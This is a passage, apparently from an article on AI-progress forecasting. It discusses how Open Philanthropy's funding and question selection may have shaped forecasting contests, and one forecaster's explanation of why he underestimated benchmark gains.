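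The outside checks were not entirely separate from the network either. Open Philanthropy paid for Steinhardt's first forecasts and the Metaculus tournament, and people close to the network chose many of the questions. A funder can influence whether a contest covers mathematics, robots or wages, and so which forecasters look good, even though it cannot change a score on the MATH benchmark.

Most of the groups made the same kind of mistake, including people with no known tie to Open Philanthropy. Todd gave two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so progress can be rapid even when scores are low. Anyone looking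 at the same graphs could have made both mistakes without reading anyone else's forecast.
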